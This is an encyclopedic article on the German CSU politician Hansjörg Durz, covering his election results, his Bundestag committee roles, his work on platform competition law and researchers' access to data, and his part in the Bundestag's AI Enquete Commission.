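# Hansjörg Durz: career and digital policy work of a CSU member of the Bundestag

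## From Neusäß town hall to the Bundestag

Hansjörg Durz (born 1971 in Augsburg) is a German politician of the Christian Social Union (CSU), a centre-right party that runs only in Bavaria. He has held the seat of Augsburg-Land in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, since October 2013. Since 2025 he has chaired the Bundestag's Committee on Digital Affairs and State Modernisation (the Digital Committee).

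### Bank, business and town council

Durz grew up in Täfertingen, a part of Neusäß, a town of about 23,000 people on the edge of Augsburg. In 1991 he took his Abitur, the school-leaving examination that qualifies students for university, at the Rhabanus-Maurus-Gymnasium in St. Ottilien. He then trained as a bank clerk before studying business administration at the University of Augsburg. In 1999 he founded an e-commerce business, which he ran as managing director until 2008.

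Durz was also active in local politics during this time. He joined the CSU in 1992 and entered the Neusäß town council in 1996. In 2002 he became deputy mayor and joined the district council (Kreistag) of the Augsburg district, which surrounds the city of Augsburg but does not include it. He became mayor in 2008. Bavarian mayors have more power than the English word suggests, because voters elect them directly and they both run the town administration and preside over the council. The term is six years, so Durz had not quite finished his when he left for Berlin.

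The Bundestag notes that its members' biographies are based on information from the members themselves, so the early dates, from the Abitur to the founding of the firm, come from Durz's own account. EconBiz's *Hansjörg Durz*, an author page in an economics search portal that draws on German National Library data, is a second source for his public offices. It lists him as mayor from 2008 to 2013 and dates his entry into the Bundestag to 22 October 2013.

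### Four elections in Augsburg-Land

The constituency covers most of the districts of Augsburg and Aichach-Friedberg and had about 231,000 eligible voters in 2025. The CSU has won it at every federal election since it was created in 1949, and only three people held it before Durz. The last of them, Eduard Oswald, sat for Augsburg-Land from 1987 to 2013. He won for the last time in 2009, with 53.0% of the vote, though some summaries of Durz's career wrongly say that Durz entered the Bundestag that year.

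The CSU chose Durz as its candidate to succeed Oswald, and in September 2013 he won with 60.6%, 7.6 points more than Oswald four years earlier. Much of that gain may have come from the CSU's strong performance across Bavaria that year. According to a brochure of the CSU-Landesgruppe, the party's regional group in the Bundestag, the CSU won all 45 Bavarian constituencies and had 56 members elected in total.

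| Election | Durz, first votes | Durz, share | CSU, share of second votes | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 105,841 | 60.6% | 53.7% | SPD, 17.7% |
| 2017 | 94,252 | 47.8% | 41.4% | SPD, 14.1% |
| 2021 | 82,423 | 40.6% | 33.3% | SPD, 14.5% |
| 2025 | 88,361 | 44.5% | 39.7% | AfD, 18.9% |

Durz lost a third of his vote share between 2013 and 2021, but his seat was never in danger because the opposition stayed divided. In 2025 the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) replaced the Social Democrats (SPD) in second place, and its candidate, Gabrielle Mailbeck, finished 50,799 votes behind Durz. *252 Augsburg-Land* (2025), the Bavarian election site's page with the preliminary count, gives the same shares for both candidates. It puts Durz's gain on 2021 at 4.2 points, not the 3.9 that the table implies, presumably because the statisticians recalculated the 2021 result for the constituency's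 new boundaries.

He has run ahead of his party each time, by 4.8 to 7.3 points. Some of this lead probably reflects tactical voting rather than a personal following. The liberal Free Democrats (FDP), who had no chance of winning the constituency, always did better on second votes than their candidate did on first votes (10.4% against 6.1% in 2017), and many of their voters probably gave their first vote to the CSU.

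### First votes, second votes and the rule of 2025

Every voter in a German federal election has two votes. The first goes to a candidate in the constituency, and the candidate with the most first votes wins, even without a majority. The second goes to a party's list in the voter's federal state, and these second votes determine how many seats each party gets.

Until 2021, every candidate who won a constituency entered the Bundestag. If a party won more constituencies than its share of second votes entitled it to, it could keep the surplus seats, and the other parties received extra seats to compensate. As a result, the Bundestag had 736 members in 2021, against a nominal size of 598.

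A 2023 reform, first applied in 2025, fixed the number of Bundestag seats at 630 and ended the guarantee that every constituency winner gets one. A party's second votes now limit how many seats it can receive in each state. Those seats go first to its constituency winners, in order of their share of the first vote, and any left over go to candidates on the party list. If a party has more winners than seats, the winners with the lowest shares get none, and their constituencies have no directly elected member. The Bavarian government and the CSU challenged the reform before the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld this part of it in July 2024.

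The CSU is an easy case to calculate, since it has only one state to think about. In 2025 it took about 6.0% of second votes nationwide. Parties that qualified for seats took about 86.3% between them, so the CSU's portion of the Bundestag was

630 × 6.0 / 86.3 ≈ 43.8, which rounds to 44 seats.

CSU candidates had come first in all 47 Bavarian constituencies, but the party received only 44 seats, so the three winners with the lowest shares of first votes did not enter the Bundestag. Durz comfortably secured a seat with 44.5% in Augsburg-Land. In Augsburg-Stadt, the city constituency next door, his party colleague Volker Ullrich won with only about 31% and lost his place in parliament. The CSU's winners in Munich South and Nuremberg North also did not receive seats.

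This ranking does not depend on the size of a candidate's lead. A CSU candidate who wins comfortably with 32% against a divided field ranks below one who wins narrowly with 40%. The rule most disadvantages candidates in cities, where the vote splits among more parties of similar strength and a candidate can finish first with less than a third of it. It also changes what counts as a safe seat for a member like Durz, whose lead of 25.6 points over the AfD would not have helped him if 44 other CSU winners had received higher shares.

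### The group, the regional group and the committees

The Bundestag's *Abgeordnetenbiografie von Hansjörg Durz* (2025) lists him under "CDU/CSU", the joint parliamentary group (Fraktion) of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU) and the CSU. The CSU runs only in Bavaria and the CDU runs in every other state, so voters in Augsburg-Land cannot vote for the CDU. Bundestag rules let members of different parties form one group if the parties share political aims and do not compete in any state, and the two parties have sat together since 1949. The Bundestag allocates speaking time, committee seats and committee chairs to groups, so the joint group gives the CSU a share in the influence of a much larger bloc.

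Within the joint CDU/CSU group, the CSU members have their own organisation, the CSU regional group, with a chair, deputy chairs and spokespeople for particular subjects. They meet separately and settle a Bavarian position before the whole CDU/CSU group decides. They made up 56 of the joint group's 311 members after the 2013 election and 44 of 208 after the 2025 election. Durz has also held posts in the regional group. He was its spokesperson on digital affairs in the 19th Bundestag term (2017 to 2021) and a deputy chair in the 20th. These posts gave him a say in what the CSU would accept, but no formal powers over a bill.

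Most of the detailed work on legislation happens in committees. After a first debate, the full house refers a bill or motion to one lead committee and usually to several others that advise it. The lead committee may hear experts and change the text, then votes on a recommendation to the full house. A typical example is the Left's motion on reform of the federal police, which appears in an agenda supplement for the Digital Committee's meeting of 8 July 2026, signed by Durz as chair (Bundestag, 2026). The interior committee had the lead, and the Digital Committee was one of three advising committees that had to vote by that day.

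The CDU/CSU group mirrors this structure with internal working groups, in which its members on a committee agree on their position beforehand. Table.Briefings lists 23 for the current term, one for each of the Bundestag's 24 standing committees except the one for election scrutiny, immunity and rules of procedure. The leader of a working group is normally the group's main spokesperson on its subject. Franziska Hoppermann has that role for digital affairs and leads the CDU/CSU members on the committee, which Durz chairs. The CDU/CSU group elected her in June 2025 by 165 votes to 12, according to Table.Media (2025).

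The chair convenes the committee, presides over its meetings and signs its recommendations to the full house. Much of this is routine. The Bundestag's *1. Änderungsmitteilung* (2026), a notice issued in Durz's name on 10 March 2026, moves the start of a public hearing on a political advertising bill to half past three. Presiding over meetings is more visible work. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokollauszug der 14. Sitzung* (2026) records Durz in the chair on 14 January 2026, when the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, came to discuss the ministry's plans. The committee had put that item on its agenda itself, without a referral from the full house. A chair can influence the timing and tone of such meetings, but has only one vote and cannot stop a bill that the majority wants.

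Parliamentary groups divide the committee chairs according to size, and each then nominates members, whom the committees can refuse to elect. The Bundestag's *Verzeichnis der Ausschüsse* (2025), the official register of committees and their chairs, records that three committees declined to elect the AfD's nominees for chair in December 2021. A deputy chair steps in when the chair is absent or the post is vacant. Durz was deputy chair of the Digital Committee throughout the 19th term. The post of chair was vacant from 25 November 2019, when Jimmy Schulz of the FDP died, until his party colleague Manuel Höferlin took over on 18 December.

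In the 20th term, Durz was the CDU/CSU group's coordinator (Obmann) on the economic affairs committee. Each group has a coordinator on each committee. Between sessions, the coordinators negotiate the agenda, whether and when to hold a hearing, and how many experts each side may invite. They also make sure their own group's members attend and vote together. Their work is less public and more partisan than a chair's. English summaries sometimes call Durz the group's "chairman" on the committee, which can confuse readers because the committee's chair was another CDU/CSU member, Michael Grosse-Brömer.

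A rapporteur (Berichterstatter) handles one bill or subject for a parliamentary group. The rapporteur reads the draft line by line, meets lobbyists and ministry officials, and takes proposed changes to the working group. If the group is in government, its rapporteur also negotiates the final wording with the coalition partner's rapporteur. A member with no title may therefore have more effect on the text of a law than the chair of the committee that handles it. Durz was rapporteur for the tenth amendment to Germany's competition act in the 19th term.

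### Offices by parliamentary term

The Digital Committee is newer than most Bundestag committees. The Bundestag set it up in February 2014, during Durz's first term, as the "Digital Agenda" committee with 16 members. According to the Bundestag register, it had 21 members in the 19th term and 33 in the 20th, and has 30 now. Durz is its first chair from the CSU. The two commissions of the 19th term in the table below are advisory bodies, not committees. The economics ministry appointed the one on competition law, and the Bundestag set up the one on artificial intelligence.

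| Term | Offices |
|---|---|
| 18th (2013–2017) | Member for Augsburg-Land from 22 October 2013; no committee chair or deputy chair |
| 19th (2017–2021) | Deputy chair of the Digital Committee; member of the economic affairs committee; digital affairs spokesperson of the CSU regional group; member of the Commission on Competition Law 4.0 and of the AI Enquete Commission |
| 20th (2021–2025) | CDU/CSU coordinator on the economic affairs committee; member of the Digital Committee; deputy chair of the CSU regional group |
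| 21st (since 2025) | Chair of the Digital Committee |

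## Competition law and platform rules, 2013 to 2025

Durz did most of his work on platform rules in the 19th term, when the CDU/CSU group governed with the SPD. That work built on two laws passed in his first term. In March 2017 the Bundestag passed the ninth amendment to the Act against Restraints of Competition (GWB), Germany's main competition law. The amendment requires the authorities to consider network effects and access to data when they assess an online platform's market power. In June 2017 the Bundestag passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which required large social networks to deal quickly with complaints about illegal content.

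The economic affairs committee, where Durz was an ordinary member, led work on the GWB, and the legal affairs committee on the NetzDG. His posts as deputy chair of the Digital Committee and digital spokesperson of the CSU regional group did not put him in charge of either law.

### The Commission on Competition Law 4.0

In September 2018 the economics minister, Peter Altmaier (CDU), set up a commission to propose changes to European competition law for the digital economy. He wanted the proposals ready by the second half of 2020, when Germany was due to chair the Council of the EU. The commission's chairs were the law professor Heike Schweitzer, the economist Achim Wambach and Martin Schallbruch, a former senior official on digital policy. Durz and Falko Mohrs (SPD) represented the coalition's members of parliament. Most of the other members were academics or lawyers.

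The commission presented 22 recommendations on 9 September 2019. Its main proposal was an EU regulation with fixed rules for dominant platforms. Under ordinary competition law, an authority has to define a market, show that a company dominates it and prove an abuse. This can take years, and by then competitors may have disappeared. The proposed regulation would instead have set some duties in advance. A dominant platform could not favour its own services over those of other sellers without an objective reason, and it would have to let users transfer their data to another provider in real time.

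The commission also wanted companies to be able to ask the European Commission whether a new kind of cooperation, such as a shared pool of data, was legal. It was more cautious about dominant companies buying start-ups and mainly recommended clearer guidance. The commission made these recommendations jointly, so it is not possible to tell which came from Durz.

The internet industry association eco (2019) agreed that competition law needed updating for the digital age but warned against disproportionate burdens on platforms, including those with great market power. The commission had already partly addressed this objection by limiting its strictest rules to dominant platforms above a certain size.

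### The tenth GWB amendment

The Bundestag (2020) published the government's bill for a tenth GWB amendment on 19 October 2020. Part of it was the routine implementation of an EU directive on the powers of national competition authorities, due by 4 February 2021. The political debate was mostly about a new Section 19a, which gave the Federal Cartel Office (Bundeskartellamt) special powers over the largest digital companies.

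Durz shared responsibility for the bill in the CDU/CSU group with Matthias Heider (CDU). Heider opened the final debate on 14 January 2021 and thanked Durz and Mohrs for their work on the text, according to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 204. Sitzung* (2021). Steffen Kotré of the AfD signed the committee's report as rapporteur, but his group abstained on the bill, so his signature does not reliably show who shaped it.

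Durz used much grander language in his speech than the coalition did in writing. He contrasted the United States, where he said platform companies set the rules of business and society, with China, where the state directs them. He called the amendment a European alternative and the birth of the "social digital market economy". He also said that the Bundestag was the first parliament in the world to adopt a competition law that could meet the challenges of digitalisation, and made the same claim to the news site EURACTIV, according to Eurasia Review's *German Law Aims To Tackle Market Power Of Digital Giants*. Rupprecht Podszun, a competition law professor in Düsseldorf, had already urged the Bundestag in an expert opinion to be the first parliament in the world to modernise competition law in this way.

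In a resolution passed with the bill, the coalition parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, called the amendment one of the first and most advanced attempts of its kind and said that it contributed to a social digital market economy. They also conceded that nobody could fully predict its effects (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie*, 2021). Kühling (2021), in *Tackling Big Tech*, agreed that the law had brought German competition rules into the 21st century, but was more reserved about Durz's talk of a birth.

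The CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens voted for the bill, and the AfD, FDP and Left abstained. No group voted against it, perhaps partly because the coalition had attached an unrelated and popular measure that doubled parents' paid leave for sick children in 2021. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, approved the law four days later. It took effect on 19 January, according to Binder Grösswang's *GWB Digitalisation Act*.

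### How Section 19a works

Section 19a does not prohibit anything by itself. The cartel office first has to designate a company as having "paramount significance for competition across markets". The company must do a substantial part of its business on networks or multi-sided markets, where a platform brings together groups such as buyers and sellers. The office then looks in particular at five things:

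- whether the company dominates one or more markets;
- its financial strength and other resources;
- its vertical integration and its activities on connected markets;
- its access to data that matter for competition;
- how far other businesses depend on it to reach suppliers and customers.

A designation expires five years after it becomes final. While it lasts, the office can prohibit specific conduct. The government's draft listed five types of conduct; the economic affairs committee expanded the list to seven and added examples. For example, the office can stop a company from ranking its own products above those of competitors, pre-installing only its own apps, or making customers use one service in order to get another. It can also act against companies that use data to keep competitors out or make it hard for users to move their data elsewhere. A company can defend its conduct as objectively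 justified, but it has to prove this.

A company can appeal against either decision. Appeals against the cartel office normally go to the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf and then to the Federal Court of Justice. For Section 19a cases, the coalition removed the first court, so appeals go directly to the Federal Court of Justice, whose ruling is final. Durz argued that this would keep the law from becoming a "paper tiger".

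The cartel office designated Amazon under Section 19a in July 2022. Amazon appealed, arguing among other things that Section 19a conflicted with EU law, and lost in April 2024. The court held that a company's economic position and resources can be enough for a designation, so the office did not have to prove actual abuse at this stage.

The office was also investigating how Amazon controls the prices of independent sellers on its German marketplace, where Amazon also sells goods itself. Amazon checks these sellers' prices automatically. If it considers a price too high, it can remove the offer or keep it out of the prominent purchase box, and the seller can lose a large part of its sales as a result. In June 2025 the office reached the preliminary view that this was illegal. In February 2026 it prohibited the practice except in special cases such as extortionate prices, and ordered Amazon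 to give up about €59 million of its gains.

The Amazon case gives mixed support to Durz's argument about speed. Amazon's appeal against its designation took less than two years, which is fast for a case of this size, but the ban on its price controls came five years after the Bundestag vote. The Federal Cartel Office has also designated Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Microsoft. Apple appealed too and lost in March 2025.

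### Objections to the amendment

The opposition mostly wanted a stricter law. Pascal Meiser of the Left asked why the cartel office should need a lengthy investigation before it could stop Amazon from disadvantaging other retailers, when the law could ban such conduct outright. Katharina Dröge of the Greens wanted all dominant companies, not just the few covered by Section 19a, to be required to open up technical interfaces. Both criticised the coalition for doing too little about "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a start-up before it can become a serious competitor.

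Durz replied that society also benefits from large platforms, especially during a lockdown, and that the law should leave them room to innovate. He said that many start-up founders hope to sell to a large company, so a ban on such takeovers in Germany alone would put German founders at a disadvantage. The coalition took the same position in the Bundestag resolution and asked the government to seek powers against these takeovers at EU level. EU-wide powers would address the concern about German founders, but they depended on negotiations that Germany did not control.

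Business objected to another part of the amendment, which gave companies a stronger right to demand data from a dominant competitor, or from one on which they depend. The digital industry association Bitkom (2021) warned that companies would hesitate to invest in data if they then had to share the results with competitors. Under the law, a dominant company only has to grant access if the data are objectively necessary for another business to compete, and it can charge a reasonable fee. The coalition added that data protection and trade secrets remained safeguarded.

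Still, the coalition acknowledged that many companies saw considerable legal uncertainty in the new data rules. It had deliberately left the rules open so that they would fit future technologies, and asked the government to report on them after four years. The official estimate was that the amendment would save business about €325,000 a year. This figure was the saving from lighter merger paperwork minus the cost of new reporting duties for fuel companies, and did not include any effect on investment in data.

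### Did the amendment help to prompt the Digital Markets Act?

The European Commission had been consulting on new platform rules since June 2020 and presented its proposal for the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on large "gatekeeper" platforms, in mid-December (Piétron and Staab, *EU gegen Big Tech*, 2021). The Bundestag passed the German amendment a month later. Some summaries of Durz's career suggest that the amendment helped to bring about the DMA, but this order of events makes that claim doubtful in its simplest form.

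In his January speech, Durz called the amendment a model for Europe but said it had already taken up many European ideas. Bavaria's digital minister, Judith Gerlach (CSU), presented it more as a German lead, saying that the EU now had to follow with the DMA, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Gerlach begrüßt GWB-Digitalisierungsgesetz* (2021).

The earlier German debate more plausibly had some influence. The Commission on Competition Law 4.0 had called for an EU platform regulation 15 months before the DMA was proposed, and drafts of Section 19a were also circulating well before the proposal. But similar reports had come from Britain, Australia, the United States and the European Commission's advisers. Schweitzer co-wrote the advisers' report of April 2019 before she presented the German one in September, so ideas were passing both ways between the German and EU debates.

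Unlike Section 19a, the DMA also requires gatekeepers to follow its main rules within six months of designation, without a separate order for each practice and without a general defence of objective justification. This is closer to what Meiser wanted than to what Durz defended. German influence is easier to see in the DMA's limits on combining personal data from different services, which closely resemble the cartel office's 2019 case against Facebook, brought before Section 19a existed.

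Germany had more visible influence on the relationship between EU and national law. The FDP had abstained partly because it wanted European rules for the whole single market, and a separate German law risked overlapping with them. The coalition's resolution instead asked for a clause in the DMA that would leave room for national rules. The final version, adopted in 2022, partly does this. Member states may not create their own gatekeeper rules to keep digital markets fair and open, but they can impose further obligations on gatekeepers under national competition law. Section 19a could therefore stay in force. This outcome was not due to Germany alone, since France and the Netherlands also pushed for a strong role for national authorities.

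Durz had also correctly predicted that European rules would take years to arrive. Gatekeepers did not have to comply with the DMA until March 2024.

### Researchers' access to platform data

Social networks often use automated systems to decide which posts to remove, and outsiders can hardly check these decisions without data from the companies. *Ein Datenzugang für die Wissenschaft* (2020), a statement from the Hochschule für Politik München to the legal affairs committee, describes researchers' lack of reliable data as a core problem in studying the effects of social media. The statement drew on Social Science One, a project in which Facebook shared data voluntarily. The risks of relying on voluntary sharing became clearer in 2021, when Facebook admitted that data it had given researchers left out about half of its US users.

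Durz called for a "research clause" in the NetzDG that would give researchers a legal right to such data. He may have been one of the first politicians to do so, as some accounts say, but academics had already raised the problem with the Bundestag in June 2020.

Germany notified the European Commission of a draft clause on information for scientific research on 28 January 2021. According to the Commission's *Änderung des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes im Hinblick auf Auskünfte für wissenschaftliche Forschung* (2021), the clause covered social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. Researchers could ask how networks' automated detection systems worked and how certain content had spread. The draft text published by the Commission allowed companies to hand over posts, complaints, the usernames of people who had spread a post and details of how they interacted with it,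 as well as training data for the detection systems. Companies had to anonymise or at least pseudonymise the data unless this would endanger the research.

In a committee paper dated 3 May, the CDU/CSU and SPD groups moved to add the clause to a pending NetzDG bill as Section 5a. Their amendment, the Bundestag's *Ausschussdrucksache 19(6)236* (2021), also required companies to state in their transparency reports how far they had given researchers access to information for evaluating their detection systems. The Bundestag passed the bill on 6 May, and the SPD-Fraktion's *Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz wird nutzerfreundlicher* (2021) presented data access as one of the bill's main benefits. To get access, researchers had to submit a plan for protecting the data, and their research had to serve the public interest. A company could still refuse if its legitimate interests clearly outweighed theirs.

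Bitkom (2021) criticised the whole NetzDG bill as another German special path when the EU was already negotiating its Digital Services Act (DSA). The official reasons for the research clause, published by the European Commission, include the importance of large networks for public debate and the public's need to understand why they restrict content. These reasons explain why researchers need data, but not why Germany could not wait for the EU. The better reply to Bitkom is that the DSA did not fully apply until February 2024, so the clause filled a gap of more than two and a half years.

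Germany repealed most of the NetzDG in May 2024, including Section 5a. Article 40 of the DSA now governs researchers' access to data. It covers only very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and requires the research to address "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. Section 5a allowed a broader range of research topics. According to the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, its main condition was that the research dealt with communication on platforms.

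The European procedure gives researchers more support than Section 5a, under which they had to approach the company themselves. Under the DSA, they apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence and data security and then formally requires the platform to provide the data. This route to non-public data opened only in October 2025. Researchers have also had difficulty getting access to public data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing them.

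### In opposition, 2021 to 2025

The CDU/CSU group went into opposition after the 2021 election. Durz now held a more senior position, as the group's coordinator on the economic affairs committee and a deputy chair of the CSU regional group, but he had much less chance of changing a law because the SPD, Greens and FDP had the majority.

After EU negotiators agreed on the DMA in 2022, the economic affairs committee invited Podszun and other experts. According to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, members mainly wanted to know how the DMA would fit with national competition law. Podszun recommended faster proceedings and stronger rights for private parties to enforce the DMA.

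The governing parties took up part of this in the eleventh GWB amendment of July 2023. It let the cartel office investigate possible breaches of the DMA in Germany, in line with the coalition's 2021 call for national authorities to have a role in enforcement. It also made it easier for the office to recover profits from companies that break competition law. More controversially, the office could now intervene in a market where competition had seriously broken down, and as a last resort break up a company, even if nobody had broken the law. The CDU/CSU group voted against the amendment. It had already rejected breaking up technology companies in the 2021 debate. Heider said then that the coalition wanted neither to break them up nor to banish them, and Durz said it did not want to destroy important platforms.

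## The AI Enquete Commission and his writing on AI

During the 19th term, while the coalition was rewriting its platform rules, Durz also sat on the AI Enquete Commission. An Enquete commission studies a complex subject to prepare the Bundestag for later decisions. Its members are parliamentarians and outside experts, all of whom can vote. It can question specialists, order studies and recommend new laws, but it cannot introduce or amend a bill. Neither the government nor the Bundestag has to follow its advice. A committee of inquiry, by contrast, investigates possible wrongdoing and can compel witnesses to appear.

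### Mandate and members

The leaders of the CDU/CSU and SPD groups agreed on the plan for the commission in May 2018. In their paper, *Einrichtung einer Enquete-Kommission im Bundestag „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (CSU-Landesgruppe, 2018), they asked whether using AI would be ethically indefensible, or even ethically required, in some areas of life. They also asked how AI would change work and collective bargaining, and which rules Germany needed at national, European and international level. They called for a balanced debate but wanted it to emphasise the opportunities, and they had already decided that Germany should become an international leader in AI.

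The Bundestag set up the commission on 28 June 2018 by a joint decision of the CDU/CSU, SPD, FDP and Left groups, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018). The commission's title in the May plan had mentioned only AI's "economic potential", and the Bundestag added social and ecological potential. The commission was to study how AI would affect society, the economy and working life, and to recommend what the state should do.

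The commission first met on 27 September, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018), and Daniela Kolbe (SPD) chaired it. It had 38 members, 19 from the Bundestag and 19 outside experts. They split much of the work among six project groups, on the economy, the state, health, work and education, mobility, and the media.

The Bundestag's membership list of June 2020, *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), lists Durz in two of these groups. They were project group 1, on AI and the economy, led by Ronja Kemmer (CDU), and project group 6, on AI and the media, led by Joana Cotar (AfD). Falko Mohrs, Durz's SPD counterpart on competition law, was also in group 1 and joined group 6 as a deputy member in June 2020.

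Both project groups published provisional findings before the final report. These findings present the majority view in each group, and members could add dissenting opinions only in the final report. The provisional findings do not record what Durz proposed or how he voted.

### Project group 1: AI and the economy

Project group 1 met from February to September 2019. In its provisional findings of December 2019, the group concluded that Germany had outstanding basic research on AI but struggled to commercialise it. Many companies were investing in AI, but it had not yet spread throughout the economy. Pilot projects rarely grew into large ones, the expansion of digital networks was behind schedule, and Germany and Europe did not have enough computing and cloud capacity of their own.

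The government planned to spend €3 billion on AI by 2025. The group noted that this was more than France or Britain planned, but little compared with countries outside Europe. It cited a comparison by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the CDU, in which a single Chinese city planned to spend €12.8 billion. Because that figure was only planned spending, it is a weak measure of how far Germany was behind. The majority wanted much more public money for start-ups, applied research and computing infrastructure.

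The group also wanted Germany to find out how AI was affecting its economy. Some members expected higher productivity and better lives, while others feared that AI would worsen existing problems with social justice and jobs. Both sides could cite studies, but the group found no generally accepted data with reliable forecasts and no clear way to separate the effects of AI from those of digitalisation in general. It therefore recommended collecting such data, setting measurable targets for the government's AI strategy and giving one central body the authority to steer that strategy.

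The group also recommended creating regulatory sandboxes, places such as a particular hospital or stretch of motorway where researchers can test a new system under lighter rules and controlled conditions. It hoped that this would bring research results into use faster. For smaller companies, it suggested advice centres, AI trainers and shared pools of data, organised for example as cooperatives. It proposed an international label for AI products, modelled on the energy labels on household appliances.

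On competition law, the group pointed to the recommendations of the Commission on Competition Law 4.0. Two of the group's members, Durz and Mohrs, had also sat on that commission and helped to produce its recommendations.

A minority also thought that the state should fund only AI that serves the common good. Members disagreed about whether an AI system is a neutral tool (an "empty shell") or already contains values. The SPD and the Greens rejected the majority's view that the protection of personal data was an obstacle in Germany and Europe. The SPD's objection mattered more in practice, because the CDU/CSU needed the SPD's votes to change the law. The actual recommendation on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, was cautious. Germany should wait for the European Commission's review before deciding on possible reforms, such as more uniform supervision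 and model documents for particular industries.

### Project group 6: AI and the media

The media group worked from October 2019 to July 2020, and the Bundestag published its provisional findings that September. The group was mainly concerned with how platforms choose what people see. Platforms' systems use large amounts of data about users' behaviour to predict which posts will hold users' attention, and the same systems select posts about politics. The group noted that users, researchers and regulators could not see how these systems worked.

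The group was cautious about how much harm this did, because nobody had systematically studied whether social networks in Germany and Europe create filter bubbles, in which people see only views close to their own. It therefore wanted large platforms to open technical interfaces through which journalists, researchers and market regulators could get data. It added that lawmakers would first have to decide who should see which data and what duties would apply to storing and using them. It also recommended a legal limit on the personal data that parties and others can use for political microtargeting, which is advertising tailored to small groups of voters.

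The group also recommended that media label AI-generated texts consistently. To counter deepfakes, which are fabricated or altered recordings of real people, it proposed an independent body to check the origin and authenticity of images, video and sound. Newsrooms, companies, the police and political institutions could all use it.

The group was more sceptical about using AI to remove content. It considered the problem of recognising a copyrighted film or song largely solved, even if someone had mirrored it or added noise. But a match does not show that the upload is illegal, because the user may have a licence or the context may make the use lawful. The group strongly advised against routinely using such upload filters without human checks. It also found hate speech filters unreliable, because irony, parody and quotation depend on context. Software could sort posts for human review, but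 the group warned that it must not block legitimate comments.

Some of the findings quickly became outdated. The group described automated journalism as software that inserts new figures into stock phrases, for example in weather and sports reports. It also reported that, for technical reasons, a social bot was highly unlikely to sway a political debate by constantly posting automatically generated content, because debates depend on context and their vocabulary keeps changing. Large language models soon weakened that argument. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could follow a discussion and write a fitting reply.

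### The report of October 2020

The commission handed its final report to Wolfgang Schäuble, the president of the Bundestag, on 28 October 2020. A Bundestag photograph (2020) shows Kemmer at the handover for the CDU/CSU. The report had more than 800 pages, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020). In their selection of extracts for trade unionists, Schröder and Röspel (2020), who had both sat on the commission, report 94 meetings and 71 dissenting opinions.

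The commission's central advice on regulation was to apply strict requirements only to high-risk uses rather than treat all AI as suspect. Transparency requirements should depend on how much harm a system could do in a particular case. The commission wanted the EU to develop a common approach on this basis, with procedures for certification and approval. It also wanted to keep the GDPR's balance between data protection and innovation, and to resolve legal uncertainty through codes of conduct and certificates. This was closer to the position of the SPD and Greens than the economy group's complaint about obstacles had been.

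The report also covered AI in public administration. German courts must be able to review what the state does, so officials who have discretion must be able to give reasons for their decisions. The commission concluded that a learning system whose reasoning outsiders cannot inspect is unsuitable for such decisions. Full automation was possible only where a law explicitly allowed it and prescribed a fixed result under given conditions. The commission left open whether systems that only advise officials needed new rules, which would depend largely on how often officials simply followed the recommendations.

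The commission paid little attention to risks from much more capable AI. It stated that no existing system came close to human abilities and that one was very unlikely to do so in the short or medium term. It therefore concentrated on "weak" AI, built for particular tasks, that was already in use or likely to arrive within a few years. AI has since progressed much faster than the commission expected. The commission's statement was a joint judgement, so it is poor evidence of Durz's own views on advanced AI.

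Schröder, a former board member of the trade union ver.di, compared the report with 21 union demands. He found full agreement on 15, including a ban on autonomous weapons, partial agreement on four and none on two, one of which was protection for whistleblowers. He had helped to write the report, but his comparison still suggests that the CDU/CSU had made considerable concessions. Petra Sitte, who sat on the commission for the Left, abstained because she objected to defining Germany's development purely in terms of competition with the United States and China, according to the left-wing weekly Jungle World.

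### What became of the recommendations

The commission could not make the government wait for its advice. In written questions published in April 2020, members of the Bundestag urged the government to act promptly on the commission's recommendations (Bundestag, 2020). They feared that it would otherwise make decisions that were hard to reverse while the commission was still working.

In June 2020, before the report came out, the coalition raised planned spending on AI from €3 billion to €5 billion as part of its pandemic recovery package. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also concentrates on high-risk uses, provides for regulatory sandboxes and requires labels for deepfakes and some AI-generated texts. The German report was probably not the main reason for this, since the European Commission had already proposed a risk-based approach in February 2020. Germany was slow to adopt sandboxes. In a later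 review of the country's AI policy, the OECD still recommended a central team to help authorities run regulatory experiments, as well as more funding.

Later laws matched the media group's ideas only in part. The NetzDG research clause of 2021 covered researchers but not journalists, whom the group had also wanted to include. That year the Bundestag also passed a copyright law that still let platforms block uploads automatically but protected some short excerpts from immediate blocking. EU limits on the use of personal data in political advertising took effect in October 2025.

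### The CDU/CSU group's line in 2023

On 4 July 2023, while EU negotiators were working on the final text of the AI Act, the CDU/CSU group adopted the position paper *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft* (2023). Like the economy group four years earlier, the CDU/CSU group called AI a "key technology". It expected AI to benefit health, transport, energy and education, and to help in dealing with climate change and pandemics.

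In a more specific motion, which the Bundestag debated on 13 October, the CDU/CSU called for a narrower legal definition of AI, centred on machine learning, and for the same interpretation of the AI Act in every member state. It also wanted only very large developers to have documentation duties for foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many purposes. Kemmer argued that start-ups and smaller companies had no big legal departments to handle the paperwork, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023).

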